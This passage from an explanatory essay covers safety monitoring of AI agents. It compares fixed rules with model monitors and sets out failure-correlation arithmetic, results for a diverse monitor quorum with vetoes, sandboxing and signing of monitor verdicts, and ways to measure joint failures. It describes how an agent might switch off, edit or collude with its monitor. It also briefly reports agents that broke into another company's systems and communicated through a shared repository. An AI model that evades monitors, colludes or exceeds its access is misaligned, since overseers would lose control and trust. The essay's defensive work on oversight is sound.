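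Simple fixed rules fail for different reasons than models do. A rule against deleting the last restore point counts restore points, so a misleading folder name doesn't affect it. It misses only the cases its author didn't anticipate, but there can be many of them. In the tests of *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, fixed rules alone approved 34.7% of unsafe changes. Even a check this weak can be valuable as a second check. Combined with a model that misses 10% of unsafe changes, a rule that misses 35% would let through 3.5% if their misses were independent. Two models that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would let through 5.5%. The rule is the better addition as long as the correlation between its misses and the model's is below about 0.14.

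### Quorums

A quorum is a group of monitors that must collectively approve an action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* selects two, four or seven models, depending on how much damage a change could do. Each has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and receives the data for that role. Reviewers in certain critical roles can block a change on their own. The researchers compared this with simpler arrangements on artificial cloud-computing scenarios:

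| Who approves the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A quorum of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A quorum of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A group of identical models was no better than an agent checking itself, as the correlation formula would predict. The 0.3% is harder to interpret because it amounts to about two approvals in 600 trials, which came from 120 scenarios the researchers built from templates. Part of the improvement may also have come from stronger models, since the one-model quorum used only a small, fast model, while the diverse quorum could also draw on two leading ones. The roles seem to have mattered too, since the quorum approved 14.8% of unsafe changes when its roles were generic. When the researchers simulated perfectly correlated failures,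 the diverse quorum approved 8.4%.

The veto explains some of the difference from Kohli's disappointing panel, which took a majority vote. In the Colombian law benchmark, at least one model nearly always had the right answer, but a majority vote overrules a lone dissenter. A veto lets one dissenter block an unsafe action, but it also lets one false alarm block a harmless one. If nine monitors each independently flag 1% of harmless actions, and any one can block, together they will block 8.6% of them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* limits this by accepting vetoes only from certain roles, and only when the reviewer's calibrated confidence is high. Without vetoes, its quorum approved 3.7% of unsafe changes.

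### Keeping the monitor out of reach

A good monitor is no use if the agent can switch it off, edit its verdict or negotiate with it. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, each reviewer runs in a separate environment with no network connection and read-only data, and the host destroys the environment after the vote. Each reviewer signs its verdict for one change, so nobody can alter the verdict or reuse it for another change. A separate gate checks the signatures before anything runs.

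This isolation removes most opportunities for the agent to reward the reviewer for colluding, since the reviewer can't remember an earlier reward or receive a later one. But the isolation has to cover every shared resource. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had communicated through an ordinary software repository. Isolation also doesn't prevent mistakes that involve no collusion.

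### Measuring joint failures

An operator therefore needs to know how often a monitor and agent fail together. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the subject, this exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The test can't expose the rest, because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. It would likewise miss the error if a monitor and an agent both firmly believed the backups were unfinished.

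Measuring directly whether two monitors fail independently requires dangerous test cases with known answers, and the number needed grows quickly as the joint miss rate falls. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. If two monitors each missed 1 dangerous action in 1,000 and were independent, both would miss 1 in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than that, an operator would have to test about three million dangerous actions without a joint miss. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes only about 300.
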